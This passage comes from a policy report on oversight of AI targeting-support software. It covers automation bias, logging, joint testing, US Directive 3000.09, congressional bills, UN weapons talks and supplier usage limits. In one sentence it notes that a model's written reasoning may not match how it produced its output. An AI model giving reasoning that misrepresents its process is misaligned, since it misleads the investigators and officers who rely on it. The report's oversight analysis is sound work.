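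A second independent source can expose mistakes that studying the screen more carefully would not, but adding a second person does not necessarily provide that independence. In the cockpit experiment by Skitka and colleagues, pairs were just as likely as individuals to follow wrong instructions and to miss events that the automation had not reported. The drone crew in the warehouse example helped because it had not seen the nomination and looked at the site itself. Such checks use scarce aircraft, and a mobile target may leave before the aircraft arrive. A rule requiring a second source is also easy to relax in wartime, as the Israeli military reportedly did when it reduced the human intelligence it required for a Lavender prediction.

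Logs might improve decisions as well as investigations, because people may take more care if they expect to answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) found that participants held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation errors. A headquarters that uses its logs mainly to check how fast officers work should not expect the same benefit.

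Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that the Pentagon keep logs and the models' written reasoning, and name one person as accountable for each engagement that involves an AI-generated target. Naming someone gives investigators a starting point, but if that person is the officer who clicked "approve", she could become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a failure she had little control over. The written reasoning can also mislead investigators, because it may not match how the model produced its output.

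### Testing officers and software together

Developers usually measure the software's accuracy, but an armed force also needs to know how accurate its officers are when they use it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

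A useful test would therefore compare software alone, officers alone, and officers with the software. It should count wrongful strikes and missed targets separately, because officers with the software may be less accurate overall than the software alone but still prevent enough wrongful strikes to justify the combination.

Such tests need realistic cases with known answers, and the military has to repeat them when the model or the procedure changes. The Pentagon may have less capacity for this, since its 2026 budget request would cut the operational testing office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

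### Why does the US autonomy directive not cover AI DSS?

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets an operator has selected. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They attribute this gap to the common assumption that such software leaves human judgement intact.

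The directive's strictest safeguard is a review by senior Pentagon leaders before development begins. Toh (2025) explains in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* that this review applies only to autonomous weapons. A drone that chose the warehouse and attacked it would normally need the review, but software that chose the warehouse and gave an officer ninety seconds to approve the strike would not, even if she approved everything it sent her.

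The directive may soon change, because in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it. A month later, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating its definitions because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A rewrite could extend the directive to AI decision support systems or loosen its existing rules.

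### What has Congress required?

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 calls targeting an "inherently governmental function", but only for missile defence. Trump signed it on 18 December 2025, according to Wilson (2025) in *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Toh, who quoted the bill three days before the signing, explains that Section 1654 stops the Pentagon from paying a company by subscription to intercept missiles. It reserves targeting, launch authorisation and engagement in missile defence for federal employees and the armed forces. The section limits contractors, but it does not require an officer to think independently about a target that software has nominated. Toh also points out that it leaves the Army's licence for Maven untouched.

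Other sections are more relevant to oversight. Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives Directive 3000.09, and Section 1533 sets up a team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act, many of them meant to speed up adoption.

Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act on 17 March 2026. Her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026) lists bans on autonomous weapons that kill without human authorisation, on using AI to spy on Americans and on using it to launch nuclear weapons. The defence secretary could waive the first ban temporarily. An officer's hurried approval of a target nomination would probably count as human authorisation, so the act would do little about de facto delegation.

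The bill has not become law. At the end of August, Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation, still listed the bill's referral to the Senate Armed Services Committee as the latest action. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI* reported that Slotkin expected her text to enter the 2027 defence bill. In June, the committee adopted a ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but it took most of the language from a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

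That draft contains several of the safeguards above. According to Liang, it would require realistic tests, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a database of failures and near misses. Recording near misses would fill a gap in accident reports. The draft would also require the Pentagon to assess whether AI erodes essential military skills. The final act's definition of the systems it covers would determine how much of this applies to software that only gives advice.

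The House version is less specific and gives the Pentagon more discretion. In late November 2026, negotiators were still working on a joint text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*. Democrats won both chambers that month, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig expects Reed to chair the Senate committee from January (*Defense Readout*, 2026). A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would restrict the use of AI in operations and establish a clear chain of human accountability, but it had no cosponsors when she announced it in June, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026).

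### Limits that suppliers set

Suppliers can also restrict how armed forces use their models, but the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how fragile such limits are. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its terms on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. Newswav reported that the Pentagon said it had no interest in either use, so the dispute was partly over who sets the limits. It also led Senate Democrats to draft legislation with some of the same limits, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). A contract can stop a use that lawmakers have not yet addressed, but the customer can go to another supplier. Neither of Anthropic's limits would have stopped an officer from approving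 targets too quickly on Maven, which used the company's model.

### What have states agreed internationally?

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched, covers decision support as well as weapons. Under it, states should train the people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. More than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024. But it is not legally binding and does not specify how much training is enough or how to check that the training worked.

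The UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects, could produce binding rules, but they concern lethal autonomous weapons. Proposals have included measures against automation bias for the operators of those weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's group of governmental experts, provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. A system that leaves the engagement to an officer falls outside this description.

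The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. States agreed that the experts would spend two years developing an instrument, but did not agree that it would be legally binding. The experts will also make recommendations on that question. About 100 countries backed the move, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

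Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one, which 163 states had called for in a UN committee the month before.

### Which rules should govern AI DSS?

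Some officials and scholars would rely on existing law and command practice. International humanitarian law already requires attackers to verify targets, whatever software they use, and commanders can adapt procedures faster than legislators can. Command practice matters, since the US Army and Navy managed similar air defence systems very differently. Minab is the hardest case for this position, because the law applied in full and the Pentagon had still been free to cut most of its civilian-harm specialists. The approach also depends on commanders keeping up good practice when they are in a hurry.

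Rosen and Anderson-Samways would add AI DSS to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's weapons policy. Their proposal includes legal reviews of the software as a "means or method of warfare" and careful human review of every AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle. An administration could do this without waiting for Congress, and the Pentagon already has a review process to build on. But a review before deployment suits a missile better than software whose models, data and users change every month. The target reviews would also take a lot of time. Spending ten minutes at each of three stages on 1,000 targets a day would take 30,000 minutes, about twice the time 20 reviewers have. Without more staff or fewer nominations, reviewers could end up hurriedly approving each target three times instead of once.

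Ingvild Bode and her colleagues favour a lifecycle approach, which would protect human agency, meaning people's capacity to deliberate and choose, at every stage of a system's life, from design and testing to use and later review. This fits what happened at Minab, where the crucial mistake came years before anyone approved the strike. But the approach risks spreading responsibility so widely that nobody has a definite duty. A designer can blame the training, an instructor the procedure and a commander the design. The approach would need to assign specific tasks, for example by stating who must correct a record after an analyst reports a change, and by when.

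A treaty or national law on AI DSS would give outsiders something to enforce. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, argues for binding rules on autonomous weapons. Some of its reasons, including algorithmic bias and weaker accountability, apply to decision support too. However, the states that have used these systems most are among those resisting a binding treaty even on weapons, and the convention works by consensus. A rule on AI DSS would also be harder to define, since the term could include anything from Maven to a search tool. It would be harder to verify too, because inspectors cannot observe whether an officer in a classified headquarters exercised judgement. If her army let them in, they could more easily check whether it keeps logs, limits reviews per shift and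 requires a recent image of every fixed target.
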